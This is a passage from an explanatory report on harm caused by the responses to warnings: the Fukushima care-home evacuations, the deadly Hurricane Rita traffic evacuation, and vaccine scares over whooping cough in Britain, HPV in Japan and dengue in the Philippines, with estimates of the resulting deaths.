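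This does not mean that the frail residents should have stayed indefinitely. Tsubokura attributes the deaths mainly to the collapse of medical care and the loss of staff who knew each patient, and less to the move itself. The evidence mostly supports him. Distance didn't matter, the first and most chaotic move was the most dangerous, and one home moved its residents 240 km with no rise in mortality. Home 4 is the main exception, and nobody has compared rushed and well-prepared evacuations of similar patients. A delay of a week or two, with supplies coming in and beds ready at the destination, would probably have saved many of those who died. In Minamisoma it would have added very little radiation exposure, though nobody could be sure of that in mid-March.

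Japan now plans for sheltering as well as evacuation, but Matsumoto and colleagues note that the official criteria for leaving or staying depend on the radiation level in the air. The criteria do not cover what the head of a nursing home should do when half the staff have left and the medicine is running out. The symposium report proposes a simulation that would predict the risk of each choice based on radiation, staffing, supplies, damage to the building and the condition of the patients.

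Written plans may not be enough. In 2006, 54 of Fukushima's 59 municipalities reported having evacuation strategies for the elderly. When an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in January 2024, the city of Wajima had designated 22 special shelters for people who needed care, but only one was able to open.

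## The Hurricane Rita evacuation, 2005

When Hurricane Rita crossed the Gulf of Mexico in September 2005, about twice as many people evacuated as Texas had planned for. The roads jammed for two days, and the evacuation killed many more Texans than the storm did. Most of the evacuees were healthy people in their own cars, and many came from places that were not at risk of flooding from the sea.

Three weeks before Rita, Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,800 people. At least 200,000 of the people it displaced had moved to Houston. Rita then grew from a tropical storm to Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, in less than 36 hours (Knabb, Brown and Rhome, 2006, *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Rita*). On Wednesday 21 September it was still 1,000 km from Galveston, a city on a low island south-east of Houston, but forecasters expected it to come ashore in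 that area. People across south-east Texas began to leave that day. The National Weather Service estimates that over 2.5 million people evacuated, while *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017) puts the number at nearly 3.7 million.

On Thursday the storm turned slightly to the right. It missed Galveston and Houston, weakened to Category 3 and came ashore early on Saturday near the Louisiana border. The sea rose by only 1 to 1.5 metres along much of the Texas coast.

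### Deaths on the road

Journeys of 12 to 36 hours were common, in temperatures close to 38°C. Cars ran out of petrol and blocked the lanes behind them. *Evacuation Planning in Texas* (2006), a report by the Texas House of Representatives' House Research Organization, describes highways that drivers could not leave to find food or a toilet. The National Guard sent trucks to refuel stranded cars, but the trucks' nozzles were made for jets and did not fit the cars.

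Meanwhile the lanes towards the coast were almost empty. Officials had a plan for contraflow (running all lanes in one direction) only on the road out of Corpus Christi, further down the coast. Improvising contraflow on Houston's highways took almost 12 hours, partly because crews had to barricade 130 ramps to prevent head-on collisions.

The heat dehydrated some people and worsened the illnesses of others. The National Weather Service lists 49 indirect deaths in the part of Texas it covered, mostly from heat and from moving the elderly. Of the 47 people whose ages it gives, 29 were 65 or older, and one was a one-year-old boy. Twenty-one of the 49 died in vehicles. Robert Eckels, who headed the county government in Houston, thought the biggest failure was communication. He told a state inquiry that people who expect a 20-hour drive can pack for one, but those who expect four or five hours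 don't bring enough petrol, water or food.

The deadliest single incident was on Friday 23 September, when a bus fire near Dallas killed 23 elderly people. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Lessons Learned from a Motorcoach Tragedy* (2007) reports that the bus was carrying 44 residents and staff from a care home in Bellaire, a city surrounded by Houston. The home did not have enough vehicles of its own. According to Metro Magazine (2007), investigators traced the fire to a wheel bearing without enough lubricant, which overheated and ignited a tyre. The owner had neglected maintenance and inspections. These were response deaths, but a well-maintained bus would have prevented them regardless of the storm warnings.

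Frail people did not have to die in such a move, as one of the care homes near Fukushima also showed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which studied 11 large evacuations to improve its own emergency planning, notes that Galveston's university hospital moved everyone out in 12 hours, using ambulances, buses, planes and helicopters. The hospital's staff had worked through such an evacuation beforehand.

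### Why the death counts differ

Counts of evacuation deaths range from 49 to more than 100. US Deadly Events' web page *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas* collects published tolls, including two that people often quote, from the Houston Chronicle and from a medical abstract by Zachria and Patel.

| Count | All deaths | Evacuation deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
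| Houston Chronicle, September 2005 | – | 107 | Texas, five days after the storm |
| House Research Organization | 118 | At least 60 | Links made in news reports |
| Zachria and Patel, 2006 | 111 | 90 | Texas |
| National Weather Service | 52 | 49 | South-east Texas only |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 130 | At least 106 | Published research |
| Baker | At least 119 | Over 100 | Deaths attributed to the storm |

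The counts differ partly because the weather service's figure leaves out the 23 people on the bus, who died outside its area. The figure of 60 is a minimum that the House Research Organization took from news reports before the state had determined the cause of each death.

The sources also classify the deaths differently. The weather service filed all 49 deaths under "excessive heat", yet its own account of one county shows that three of them were carbon monoxide poisonings in homes without electricity. The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (2015) cites a later state tally that attributes only ten of 139 deaths to overheating. Of the 139 people, 73 died before Rita reached Texas, so the storm can't have killed them directly. Deaths after landfall could still be due to the evacuation. US Deadly Events lists some deaths that are hard to classify, including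 those of a child from Houston who drowned in a swimming pool in Austin and a man who fell while preparing for the storm.

US Deadly Events attributes 55 to 60 deaths to illness, heat or the evacuation in general, but some evacuees who had heart attacks in their cars would have had them at home. At a typical death rate of about 7 per 1,000 people a year, around 70 out of 3.7 million people would die on an ordinary day. But a list drawn up within days or months will miss people who died later because the journey damaged their health.

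The storm itself killed about six people in Texas, most of them hit by falling trees. Even the low figure for deaths in the evacuation, 60, is about ten times that.

Evacuations this large usually kill fewer people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports one death from the evacuation before Katrina, when about 2 million people left, mostly in stages, and officials opened contraflow lanes early.

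### The people who would have drowned

Rita itself killed few people, partly because the evacuation worked where the storm struck. In Cameron Parish, on the Louisiana coast, the sea rose by at least 4.5 metres and destroyed all of the roughly 500 homes in Holly Beach. Hakai Magazine's *How Hurricane Katrina Saved Cameron Parish* reports that nobody had stayed on the parish's coast. Robert Broussard, who as a child had survived a 1957 hurricane in an attic, told the magazine that without Katrina his family would have stayed and drowned.

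Nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths the parish's evacuation prevented, but the parish had 6,600 residents, so a few hundred is plausible. If so, the evacuation as a whole may have saved more people than it killed, but that would not justify the departures from inland Texas.

If 107 of 3.7 million evacuees died, the average risk of leaving was only about 1 in 35,000. Suppose that a direct hit would kill 1 in 100 of those who stayed on Galveston's low ground, and that leaving would save them all. Leaving would then be safer if the probability of a direct hit exceeded a warning threshold of about 0.3%, and the real probability was far higher. For people inland, with perhaps a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a direct hit, leaving would be more dangerous than staying even if a direct hit were certain.

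### Forecast, orders and television

Emergency planners call it a "shadow evacuation" when people outside the danger zone leave too. Officials ordered 1.8 million Texans to leave, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites an estimate that two-thirds of those who left had no need to. If 3.7 million people left, about 2.5 million went unnecessarily, and at least 1.9 million went without an order. Most of the excess would then have come from people who had not been ordered to leave, and the rest from orders that covered too large an area. With the lower estimate of 2.5 million evacuees in total, overly broad orders could account for more than half of the excess. These figures are rough and come from different sources.

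*An In-Person Survey Investigating Public Perceptions of and Responses to Hurricane Rita* (Zhang, Morss and colleagues, 2007) reports that errors in the storm's predicted track were smaller than the average of the previous decade, although errors in its predicted strength were nearly twice the average. Forecasters expected Rita to turn later than it did, which put Galveston and Houston in its predicted path. That was a good reason to evacuate Galveston, but the sea would not have threatened inland suburbs even on that path.

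Officials were much less precise. The governor urged everyone along about 500 km of coast, from Beaumont to Corpus Christi, to leave. *Caregivers and families in medical special needs shelters* cites a press release in which Houston's mayor and Eckels asked for voluntary evacuation of "flood areas and mobile homes". Residents had no map of evacuation zones to check whether this included them. The mayor also told people, "Don't follow the example of New Orleans". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission blames the size of the evacuation on such broad instructions and on "fear tactics".

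According to the National Weather Service, a largely voluntary evacuation was already filling the roads on Wednesday, before the mandatory order for the coast took effect at 6 p.m. The plan had been for Galveston to leave first. Michael Lindell, a disaster researcher, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane lessons* that people do not usually leave three days before a storm, but Katrina had "spooked" them.

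Students of Zhang and colleagues interviewed 120 residents of Galveston, Houston and the Beaumont area six months after Rita. Of the 109 evacuees who gave a main reason for leaving, 33 named the storm or its forecast, 31 their own or their family's safety, and 17 a mandatory order. Only 11 named Katrina, but 55% of all respondents said it had influenced their decision. The majority said television was their most important source of forecasts, and more than half checked the forecast "constantly" in the last two days before the storm.

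The students surveyed people they approached on beaches and fishing piers and in shops. Only 24 of the 120 respondents lived in the Houston area, which matters most for this question, and most of the others lived in places where leaving was sensible. About 80% of respondents also said that local authorities had ordered or encouraged them to go, so even people who gave the forecast as their reason may have been responding partly to officials.

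Television's contribution is the hardest to isolate because it carried the forecasts, the officials' statements and the pictures of New Orleans together. Maya Hart, who fled Galveston with her family, blamed "all the hype on television" when she spoke to the news organisation Public Health Watch in 2026. Few people in the survey gave news coverage as their main reason for leaving, though viewers may not know how much it affected them.

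Fear left over from Katrina looks like the main cause of the excess evacuation, and officials made it worse by repeatedly invoking New Orleans. Floridians had seen the same pictures of Katrina, yet when Hurricane Wilma approached a month after Rita, as many as 80% of people under evacuation orders in some parts of Florida stayed home. Florida had stricter building codes and more recent practice with hurricanes, while Texans had little experience of their own from which to judge that a house well inland was probably safe.

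### Zones, routes and fuel

In March 2006 the governor issued an executive order to carry out the recommendations of a task force on the evacuation. The regional council for Houston and Galveston then worked with 13 counties on two maps. One shows the routes out, and the other groups ZIP codes into evacuation zones so that officials can send the people nearest the coast first. Anyone can look up an address's zone. The maps also let officials in one county see who is leaving from the next, whereas in 2005 each city had planned mainly for its own residents.

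Texas prepared contraflow plans for the main highways, widened some hard shoulders to serve as extra lanes and installed traffic sensors. The state's transport department set up a group to keep fuel available along the routes and looked for petrol stations that could serve long queues. The state now has a voluntary register of people who need help to leave, and Galveston County plans to collect those on the register by bus.

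A clear boundary helps people tell whether a warning applies to them, but some people outside it will leave anyway. When a chemical plant caught fire in Apex, North Carolina, in 2006, officials described the evacuation area very clearly. About 17,000 people inside the area left, and emergency managers estimated that more than 30,000 people outside it left too.

### Ike, Harvey and Galveston in 2026

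Most Rita evacuees in Zhang and colleagues' survey said they would evacuate again. Only 11 of 111 said they definitely or probably would not, but eight of the 11 lived in the Galveston area, where staying is most dangerous. Another 32 said they would leave earlier next time, which could make the traffic worse.

Hurricane Ike tested these intentions in September 2008. The National Weather Service warned that people who stayed in one- or two-storey houses on parts of the coast faced "certain death". More than 1.5 million people left, and their journeys averaged six to eight hours, compared with 18 to 24 before Rita. The Texas Tribune cites a count of 74 deaths connected with Ike in Texas, only seven of them before landfall.

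Traffic moved better during Hurricane Ike partly because tens of thousands of people ignored orders to leave, many because they remembered Rita. Eric Pallares had spent 25 hours driving to Dallas in 2005 with a newborn son and come home to a few fallen trees. He stayed for Ike while water rose 30 cm inside his house, and said he would probably do the same again. Two weeks after the storm, an article that Baker cites carried a headline saying that the "certain death" warning had failed. Even if everyone who died after landfall had disobeyed orders to leave, more than 99% of the people who disobeyed survived. Those survivors will remember the "certain death" warning when they hear the next one.

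In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey stalled over south-east Texas and rained for days. The governor suggested that people in Houston leave, but the city's mayor, Sylvester Turner, and the head of the county government told them to stay. Turner argued that putting millions of people on the road would be more dangerous, and Rita was the obvious precedent. The storm flooded more than 500,000 vehicles, according to *Did Harvey Learn from Katrina?*, so evacuees stuck in traffic might have been caught in the floods. The National Hurricane Center later counted 36 direct deaths in the county that contains most of Houston. An evacuation as deadly as Rita's would have killed more people than that, even if it had prevented all 36 deaths. A better one, like Ike's, might have saved lives on balance. But heavy rain can flood streets far from the coast, and nobody could predict which neighbourhoods would need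 to leave.

Galveston is different because the sea is the main danger and everyone knows where it will come from. Even so, officials there are wary of ordering a mass evacuation. Jesse Ryholt, the county's emergency management coordinator, told Public Health Watch in 2026 that "it would really, really take a lot for us to make that call". Individual cities can still order their own residents to leave. The county has not needed a mass evacuation since it adopted the new maps, so nobody knows how well the maps would work in one.

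Waiting for a more certain forecast was less risky when officials had more notice of a storm. Brian Murray, an emergency manager in the neighbouring county that includes Houston, said that most hurricane plans assume 120 hours between a storm's arrival in the Gulf and its landfall. Because storms now strengthen faster, his office is trying to work out how to do the same work in 60 hours. During Rita, the drive alone took some people 36 hours.

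## Vaccine scares in Britain, Japan and the Philippines

Most deaths in the Rita evacuation came within days of the warning. Deaths from refusing a vaccine come much later, so officials have time to correct a mistaken warning before it causes most of its harm. Officials in Britain and Japan were slow to make that correction.

The hazard in these cases is harm from the vaccine, and the deaths from the response to the warning are deaths from diseases that people caught because they, or those around them, had not been vaccinated. The warning in Britain came from doctors who published a suspicion that later research did not support. In Japan, the health ministry stopped recommending a vaccine but never declared it unsafe. In the Philippines, a manufacturer disclosed that its vaccine posed a real danger to a minority of the children who had received it.

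### Whooping cough vaccine in Britain

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that causes weeks of coughing fits and is most dangerous to babies. It killed about 300 people a year in England and Wales before routine vaccination began in 1957 (Amirthalingam, Gupta and Campbell, 2013, *Pertussis immunisation and control in England and Wales, 1957 to 2012*). By 1972 doctors were reporting just over 2,000 cases a year, the fewest on record.

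In January 1974, doctors at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, described 35 children they had treated over 11 years for severe neurological illness. All had shown signs of it shortly after a dose of whooping cough vaccine. Two died, four recovered, and most of the others had lasting epilepsy, intellectual disabilities or both. Prabhu (2025) recounts in *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare* that the doctors knew some of this could be coincidence, because almost all babies have several vaccinations. They also found that 12 of the children had shown signs of vulnerability, such as convulsions, before the vaccine. They still concluded that the vaccine had probably caused the damage.

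Doctors will always find some cases like these, even if the vaccine is harmless. A baby who has three doses in the first year spends three of its 52 weeks, or about 6%, in the week after a dose. If a neurological illness strikes at random times, about 6% of cases in vaccinated babies will begin in one of those weeks. To find out whether the vaccine causes any additional cases, researchers have to compare those weeks with others, or sick children with healthy ones, and the 1974 paper made neither comparison.

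Newspapers and television covered the story. Parents who believed that the vaccine had injured their children founded an association to campaign for compensation, and a speaker in the House of Commons put the number of brain-damaged children at between 1,000 and 2,000. Critics also argued that vaccination had not reduced whooping cough. They had some grounds, since a 1969 survey had found that the vaccines used before 1968 prevented only 20% to 30% of cases, but manufacturers had since made a stronger vaccine.

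The government's expert committee on vaccination kept recommending the vaccine, but the government ran no major campaign to support it. In a 1977 survey in The Times, 47 of 97 general practitioners said they would not recommend the vaccine unless a parent asked for it.

The share of children in England given the vaccine by age two fell from 79% in 1973 to 31% in 1978, and to as low as 9% in some areas. The first of three epidemics followed, from 1977 to 1979. Prabhu gives more than 102,500 reported cases and an estimated 36 deaths, mostly of babies. Amirthalingam and colleagues give 38 deaths, about 5,000 hospital admissions and 83 cases of convulsions.

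The scare clearly caused many of these cases. Children under five, the group with low vaccine coverage, caught whooping cough at a much higher rate than in earlier epidemics, and the rate was highest where coverage was lowest.

The number of deaths the scare caused is less certain. In 1970–73, when coverage was still high, whooping cough killed about 13 babies per million each year. With about 600,000 births a year, that rate would have produced some 24 deaths from 1977 to 1979 without any scare, so the scare would account for only 12 of the 36. But the death rate had been falling for decades. If it had kept falling as fast as it did just before the scare, about 12 babies would have died, and the scare would account for 24 deaths. The usual figure of 36 therefore probably overstates the deaths the scare caused in this epidemic, though it leaves out the two later epidemics.

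### One injury in 310,000 doses

The National Childhood Encephalopathy Study, the first large study of the whooping cough vaccine's risk, seemed to confirm that the vaccine could cause harm. It examined about 1,000 children admitted to hospital with diseases of the brain and nervous system between 1976 and 1979, and compared them with matched healthy children. Only 35 of the sick children had received the vaccine in the seven days before they fell ill. From these cases, the researchers estimated in 1981 that the vaccine caused lasting damage once in every 310,000 doses. Because there were so few cases, the plausible range was from 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 5.3 million.

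This estimate was probably too high, but even if it was correct, parents had little reason to refuse the vaccine. When coverage fell from 79% to 31%, children missed roughly 860,000 doses a year. If 1 dose in 310,000 caused a lasting injury, missing those doses would have prevented about three such injuries a year, compared with thousands of hospital admissions and at least a dozen additional deaths over the epidemic. At the pessimistic end of the range, it would have prevented about 16 a year, and the comparison would have been much closer. Parents in 1975 did not have this estimate, and many of the doctors they asked were also unsure.

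Researchers later abandoned the figure. A re-analysis of the study's data and three other large controlled studies found no evidence that the vaccine caused permanent neurological illness. In 1988 the High Court ruled that nobody had proved the link, and in 1990 John Cherry, an American specialist in children's infectious diseases, called the supposed brain disease a myth. Geneticists have since explained some cases like the original ones. Children with Dravet syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, may have their first seizure when a vaccine gives them a fever, but they already have the disorder.

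"Myth" is slightly too strong a word for the vaccine's link to short-term illness. According to the encephalopathy study's final report in 1993, the vaccine might on rare occasions be associated with severe acute illness. *Prevention of Pertussis, Tetanus, and Diphtheria with Vaccines in the United States* notes that the US Institute of Medicine also thought the evidence favoured a causal link with acute encephalopathy, a sudden disturbance of the brain. The vaccine also often caused fever and pain, so parents had some reason to distrust it.

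### How Britain recovered

Parents began to change their minds when the disease came back. In December 1977, with 1,200 new cases a week, newspapers reported that a rush for the vaccine could cause a shortage. The government did not plan a proper publicity campaign until the second epidemic approached in 1982. That year, the palace announced that the baby Prince William had received the vaccine. The government later paid general practitioners to reach coverage targets. Coverage passed 75% in 1988 and reached 92% in 1992, 18 years after the hospital's paper.

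Meanwhile, the government had begun compensating families for damage attributed to vaccines, paying £10,000 each to 349 children in 1979 and 255 more in 1980. Like Japan's certificates for disaster-related deaths, these payments did not establish the cause. The health minister had to explain in 1981 that nobody could use the number of payments to calculate the vaccine's risk.

Most rich countries eventually replaced the vaccine with one that contains only selected parts of the bacterium. The new vaccine causes fewer fevers but protects less well, and whooping cough has returned in countries that use it. Some of today's cases may therefore be a late effect of the scare, although the old vaccine's real side effects were also a reason to replace it.

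*Impact of anti-vaccine movements on pertussis control* (Gangarosa et al., 1998) compared whooping cough in 12 countries. Hungary, Poland, East Germany and the United States had kept vaccination coverage high. Anti-vaccine movements had disrupted vaccination in the other eight, which included Britain, Sweden, Japan and West Germany. Whooping cough was 10 to 100 times more common in those eight. Differences in how countries record cases might explain part of a tenfold difference, but hardly a hundredfold one. The comparison does not include deaths.

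Four weeks after that article appeared in The Lancet, the journal published a paper on 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). British parents again began to refuse a vaccine because of a small case series. The journal did not retract the paper until 2010. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986* (2003) traces both disputes to a suspicion of vaccines among British doctors and the public that goes back to the compulsory vaccination laws of the nineteenth century.

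### HPV vaccine in Japan

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sexual contact and causes nearly all cervical cancer. A vaccine prevents infection with the most dangerous types but does not cure an existing infection, so it works best in girls who have not yet had sex. Japan began offering it free to girls aged 12 to 16 in 2010 and added it to the national vaccination programme in April 2013.

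Within weeks, newspapers and television reported on girls who had developed chronic pain, headaches or movement disorders after the injection. In June 2013 the health ministry suspended its "proactive recommendation" of the vaccine. The vaccine stayed free and parents could still ask for it, but the authorities no longer encouraged them to. Investigators later found no evidence that the vaccine had caused the symptoms.

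Few parents asked for the HPV vaccine. In *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan*, Yagi, Ueda and colleagues (2024) calculated how many girls from each school year had received at least one dose at the routine age.

| Year of birth (April to March) | Girls with at least one dose |
|---|---|
| 1994–1999 | 72.0% |
| 2000 | 14.0% |
| 2001 | 1.5% |
| 2002 | 0.8% |
| 2003 | 1.7% |
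| 2004 | 10.2% |
| 2005 | 23.7% |
| 2006 | 25.2% |

Coverage collapsed between girls born in 1999 and those born in 2001. It partly recovered among girls born from 2004 onward, after the ministry asked local governments in 2020 to post information about the vaccine to eligible girls.

The ministry had never said that the vaccine was dangerous, but parents who heard that it had stopped recommending the vaccine two months after adding it to the programme could easily conclude that officials knew of a danger. Yagi and colleagues cite research showing that public concern grew the longer the suspension lasted. In 2015, a World Health Organization (WHO) committee criticised Japan for making policy on weak evidence and leaving young women vulnerable to cancer. The ministry decided in November 2021 to resume its recommendation and did so in April 2022, almost nine years after the suspension.

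### Five thousand projected deaths

The best-known estimate of the consequences comes from a model by Kate Simms and colleagues, which ESMO's *HPV Vaccine Hesitancy* (2020) summarises. It projects 24,600 to 27,300 additional cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 additional deaths over the lifetimes of women born from 1994 to 2007.

Hokkaido University's *HPV vaccine hesitancy in Japan could result in 5,000 additional death* (2020) describes how researchers estimated the cancers and deaths caused by lost vaccinations. They used Japanese data on how common HPV is, how many women attend screening, and how many get cervical cancer and die of it. They then projected cancers and deaths with the coverage Japan actually had and with coverage of about 70% from 2013 onwards, and took the difference.

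Almost none of these women have died yet, because cervical cancer usually takes many years to develop after infection and a woman born in 2002 is only 24 in 2026. The 5,000 deaths are a forecast, and newspapers should not report them as deaths the suspension has already caused. The forecast depends on how long the vaccine's protection lasts, how many women attend screening in the 2040s and how well doctors can treat the cancer by then. The published range is too narrow to allow for all of this. Better screening could lower the number considerably.

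The central assumption, that the HPV vaccine prevents cancer, has held up well. In England, women vaccinated at 12 or 13 later had 87% fewer cervical cancers than unvaccinated women. No vaccinated woman in England aged 20 to 24 died of the disease between 2020 and 2024, according to The Conversation's *The HPV vaccine works* (2026), though few women that age die of it even without vaccination. In Japan, researchers have already found more infections with the two most dangerous types of HPV, and more abnormal cells at screening, among women born in 2000, the first birth year with low vaccination coverage.

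The model also gives a rough estimate of the risk that would have justified the ministry's decision. For girls born in 2008, it projects 700 to 800 additional deaths if coverage stays near zero. At 70% coverage, about 370,000 of them would have had the vaccine, so about one girl dies for every 500 who miss it. To justify withholding the recommendation indefinitely, the vaccine would have had to kill about 1 girl in 500, or do equally serious harm. If the ministry thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the reported symptoms were real side effects, those symptoms would have had to be as bad as one death in 50 girls, which is far more harm than anyone reported.

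A short suspension does less harm, because a girl who misses the vaccine at 12 can usually have it at 13 with little loss of protection. If the ministry had paused for six months while experts examined the cases, and then invited everyone who had missed a dose, the response might have caused very few deaths. Most of the deaths it did cause came from keeping the suspension in place after the evidence had arrived, while one school year after another became too old for free vaccination.

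### Catching up

Simms and colleagues calculated that Japan could still prevent 3,000 to 3,400 of the projected deaths if it acted in 2020. It would have to vaccinate 70% of 12-year-olds and 50% of girls aged 13 to 20 who had missed the vaccine, using a newer version that protects against nine types of HPV.

Japan started two years later. Its catch-up programme offered free vaccination from April 2022 to March 2025 to women born between 1997 and 2007, some of whom were already in their mid-twenties. Among girls born in 2010, the first to reach the eligible age after the recommendation returned, only 2.8% had a dose in their first year of eligibility. They had several more years to get one, and Yagi and colleagues projected that their coverage would level off at about 43% if girls in each school grade continued to get vaccinated at 2022 rates. WHO's target is 90%. According to a June 2026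 article in The Conversation, the catch-up campaigns could close only part of the gap.

Uptake of HPV vaccine also fell sharply in Denmark and Ireland in the mid-2010s after similar reports of illness. In Ireland it fell from almost 90% of eligible girls to about half. ESMO suggests that Japan's decision may have influenced opinion in both countries. But their governments kept recommending the vaccine and campaigned for it with doctors and patients' groups, and uptake was rising again within a few years. Three countries are too few to prove that the official recommendation caused the recovery, but it is the most obvious difference between Japan's response and theirs.

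### Dengue vaccine in the Philippines

The warning in the Philippines was accurate. In November 2017 the drug company Sanofi Pasteur announced that Dengvaxia, its vaccine against the mosquito-borne virus dengue, could make a later infection worse in people who had never had dengue. A second dengue infection is usually more dangerous than the first. In people who have never been infected, the vaccine seems to act like a silent first infection, so their first real one is as dangerous as a second.

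By then over 830,000 Filipino schoolchildren had received at least one dose. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019) used five years of data from the company's trials to estimate what would happen to these children. The table below shows the relative risk of severe dengue, with the risk for an unvaccinated child who has never had dengue set to 1.

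| | Never had dengue | Had dengue before |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Vaccinated | 2.32 | 0.44 |

The vaccine cut the risk of severe dengue by 84% for children who had already had dengue and more than doubled it for those who hadn't. The overall effect depends on the relative size of the two groups, and Flasche's team assumed that 85% of the children were in the first. For 100 children in that proportion, the risks add up to 250 without the vaccine and 72 with it, a reduction of 71%. The vaccine prevented about ten severe cases for each one it caused.

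These numbers are rough. The increase in severe dengue among trial participants aged 9 to 16 could have been due to chance, and it became statistically clear only when the researchers included younger children. The estimate that the vaccine also prevented about ten deaths for each one it caused is speculation, as Flasche and colleagues say, because nobody died of dengue in the trials.

A favourable average did little to reassure the parents of the roughly 125,000 children who had never had dengue, especially as nobody knew which children they were. If a vaccinated child died of dengue, doctors could not tell whether the vaccine had caused the death or failed to prevent it. Parents and journalists tended to blame the vaccine. But the school programme had started only in April 2016, and in the trials the increased risk appeared about two years after the first dose, so the vaccine can have caused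 few of the deaths in the first months after the announcement.

### The warning that came first

In March 2016 Antonio and Leonila Dans, of the University of the Philippines, and several colleagues wrote to the health secretary, Janette Garin, to warn her about the dengue vaccine. According to Scientific American's *How the World’s First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*, they had noticed that vaccinated Asian children aged two to five were seven times as likely as unvaccinated ones to go to hospital with serious dengue in the third year of the trials. The results for older children were better on average but did not rule out harm to some of them. In the letter, quoted by GMA News, the doctors also warned that side effects could cause "a public furor, especially if any children die". The department began vaccinating the following month.

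The department had some reason to go ahead. WHO supported using the vaccine in places where at least 70% of people had already had dengue, which was true of the regions chosen. The company also had no good way to distinguish antibodies produced by the vaccine from those produced by infection until a new test allowed it to establish in 2017 who was at risk. But the department could have waited or told parents about the doubt. Parents instead learned of it from the manufacturer, 19 months after the first injections.

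Other countries responded to the announcement by changing the vaccine's label and the rules for its use. In the Philippines, the announcement became a political scandal. Politicians accused the officials who had bought the vaccine, and people claimed that it had killed children. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* describes divisive and sometimes false reporting. According to *The importance of effective risk communication and transparency* (2020), the health department split between staff who defended its reputation and staff who had to monitor the vaccinated children.

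The distrust spread to vaccines for other diseases. Heidi Larson and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in 2018 and compared their answers with those from a 2015 survey. LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy* reports that the share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82% to 21%.

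This is one of the clearest measurements of spillover, but it counts only people who "strongly agree". WHO's representative in the country said that the share who agreed at all that vaccines were important, safe or effective had fallen from close to 100% to between 60% and 80%. Many people had become less certain without turning against vaccines. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* found that confidence had begun to recover by 2019 but was still below its earlier level.

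Larson said Sanofi's announcement had inflamed existing political tensions. Dans, Dans and colleagues (2019) replied to the survey in *Cause and consequence of loss in vaccine trust*. Three of the five had signed the 2016 letter. That letter suggests that trust fell not only because of politics but also because the department had gone ahead despite a specific warning from specialists. Parents had reason to lose some trust in the department, but much less reason to distrust the measles vaccine, which doctors had used for decades. However, the same health workers gave both the dengue and measles vaccines. Yu, Lasco and David (2021) interviewed Filipinos in towns and villages for *Fear, Mistrust, and Vaccine Hesitancy* and found that people directed their fear mainly at these workers, whom some mothers called child killers.

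### Did the dengue scare cause the measles deaths?

By October 2019 the Philippines had recorded about 42,000 measles cases and more than 500 deaths that year, compared with 128 deaths in the same period of 2018. Francisco Duque, by then the health secretary, told the news site SciDev.Net in *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear* (2019) that the deaths of more than 500 children were linked to reluctance to vaccinate, which had "contributed to the already worsening problem of low vaccine coverage". His claim was more limited than the common use of the figure as the death toll of the dengue scare.

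Measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people need to be immune to stop it, and the Philippines had never vaccinated that many children. CDC, the American public health agency, describes large outbreaks there in 2013 and 2014, well before the dengue vaccine arrived. *An Assessment of the Expanded Program on Immunization (EPI) in the Philippines* (Ulep and Uy, 2021), a study from the government's own research institute, attributes the decline in vaccination mainly to supply problems. The health department's attempts to buy vaccines had failed almost every year, and two technical staff at its head office ran the whole national programme. Coverage dropped to about 65% in 2014 because clinics had run out of vaccine, when public confidence was 95%. In one region, coverage halved from 80% in 2013 to 40% in 2017.

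The scare could still have made things worse in 2018, and the usual evidence is a collapse in vaccination coverage that year. *Beyond the Dengvaxia scare* (2019) reports that the share of young children with all basic vaccinations fell from 77% in 2013 to 70% in 2017, and that the health department then put it at only 40% for 2018. The 2017 and 2018 figures may not be comparable, because surveys and clinic records give very different results in the Philippines. WHO and UNICEF's *Philippines* (2026) lists both kinds of figures for the first dose of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

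| Year | Coverage reported by the government | WHO and UNICEF estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 78% | 87% |
| 2015 | 63% | 83% |
| 2016 | 81% | 87% |
| 2017 | 69% | 87% |
| 2018 | 66% | 87% |
| 2019 | 73% | 87% |

Most of the drop in the government's figures came in 2017, and Sanofi made its announcement only at the end of November. That year, officials also changed how they estimated the number of children. The reported figure was even lower in 2015, before any child in the school programme had received the dengue vaccine.

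The dengue scare could still have put parents off vaccines, even though the figures in the other column are flat. Surveys support the estimates for 2016 and 2019, but WHO and UNICEF filled in 2018 by assuming that it lay between them, which would hide a temporary dip. Babies also get the vaccine in that column months before the measles vaccine, so a parent could have accepted the first and refused the second. WHO and UNICEF name doubts after the dengue affair as one possible reason for the reported decline, along with the difficulty of reaching remote areas.

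Even on the worst official figures, the scare would account for a minority of the unvaccinated children. Suppose 100 children were born each year from 2014 to 2018, and coverage was 70% for those born in each of the first four years but 40% for those born in 2018. Then 180 of the 500 children would be unvaccinated, but only 30 of them, or one in six, because of the scare. Its share of the deaths could be larger, because those 30 would be the youngest and measles is especially dangerous to babies, and because frightened parents may also have kept older children away from catch-up campaigns. The scare probably contributed to the measles deaths, perhaps to a hundred or so, but nobody has shown that it caused most of them.

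The Philippines also lost its dengue vaccine. Dengue killed 561 people there in the first seven months of 2019, about as many as measles killed in the first nine months. WHO recommended testing children first and vaccinating only those who had already had dengue. Flasche's team thought this would be difficult and costly to organise in schools, and the available test sometimes gave wrong results.

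## Warnings about antidepressants for young people

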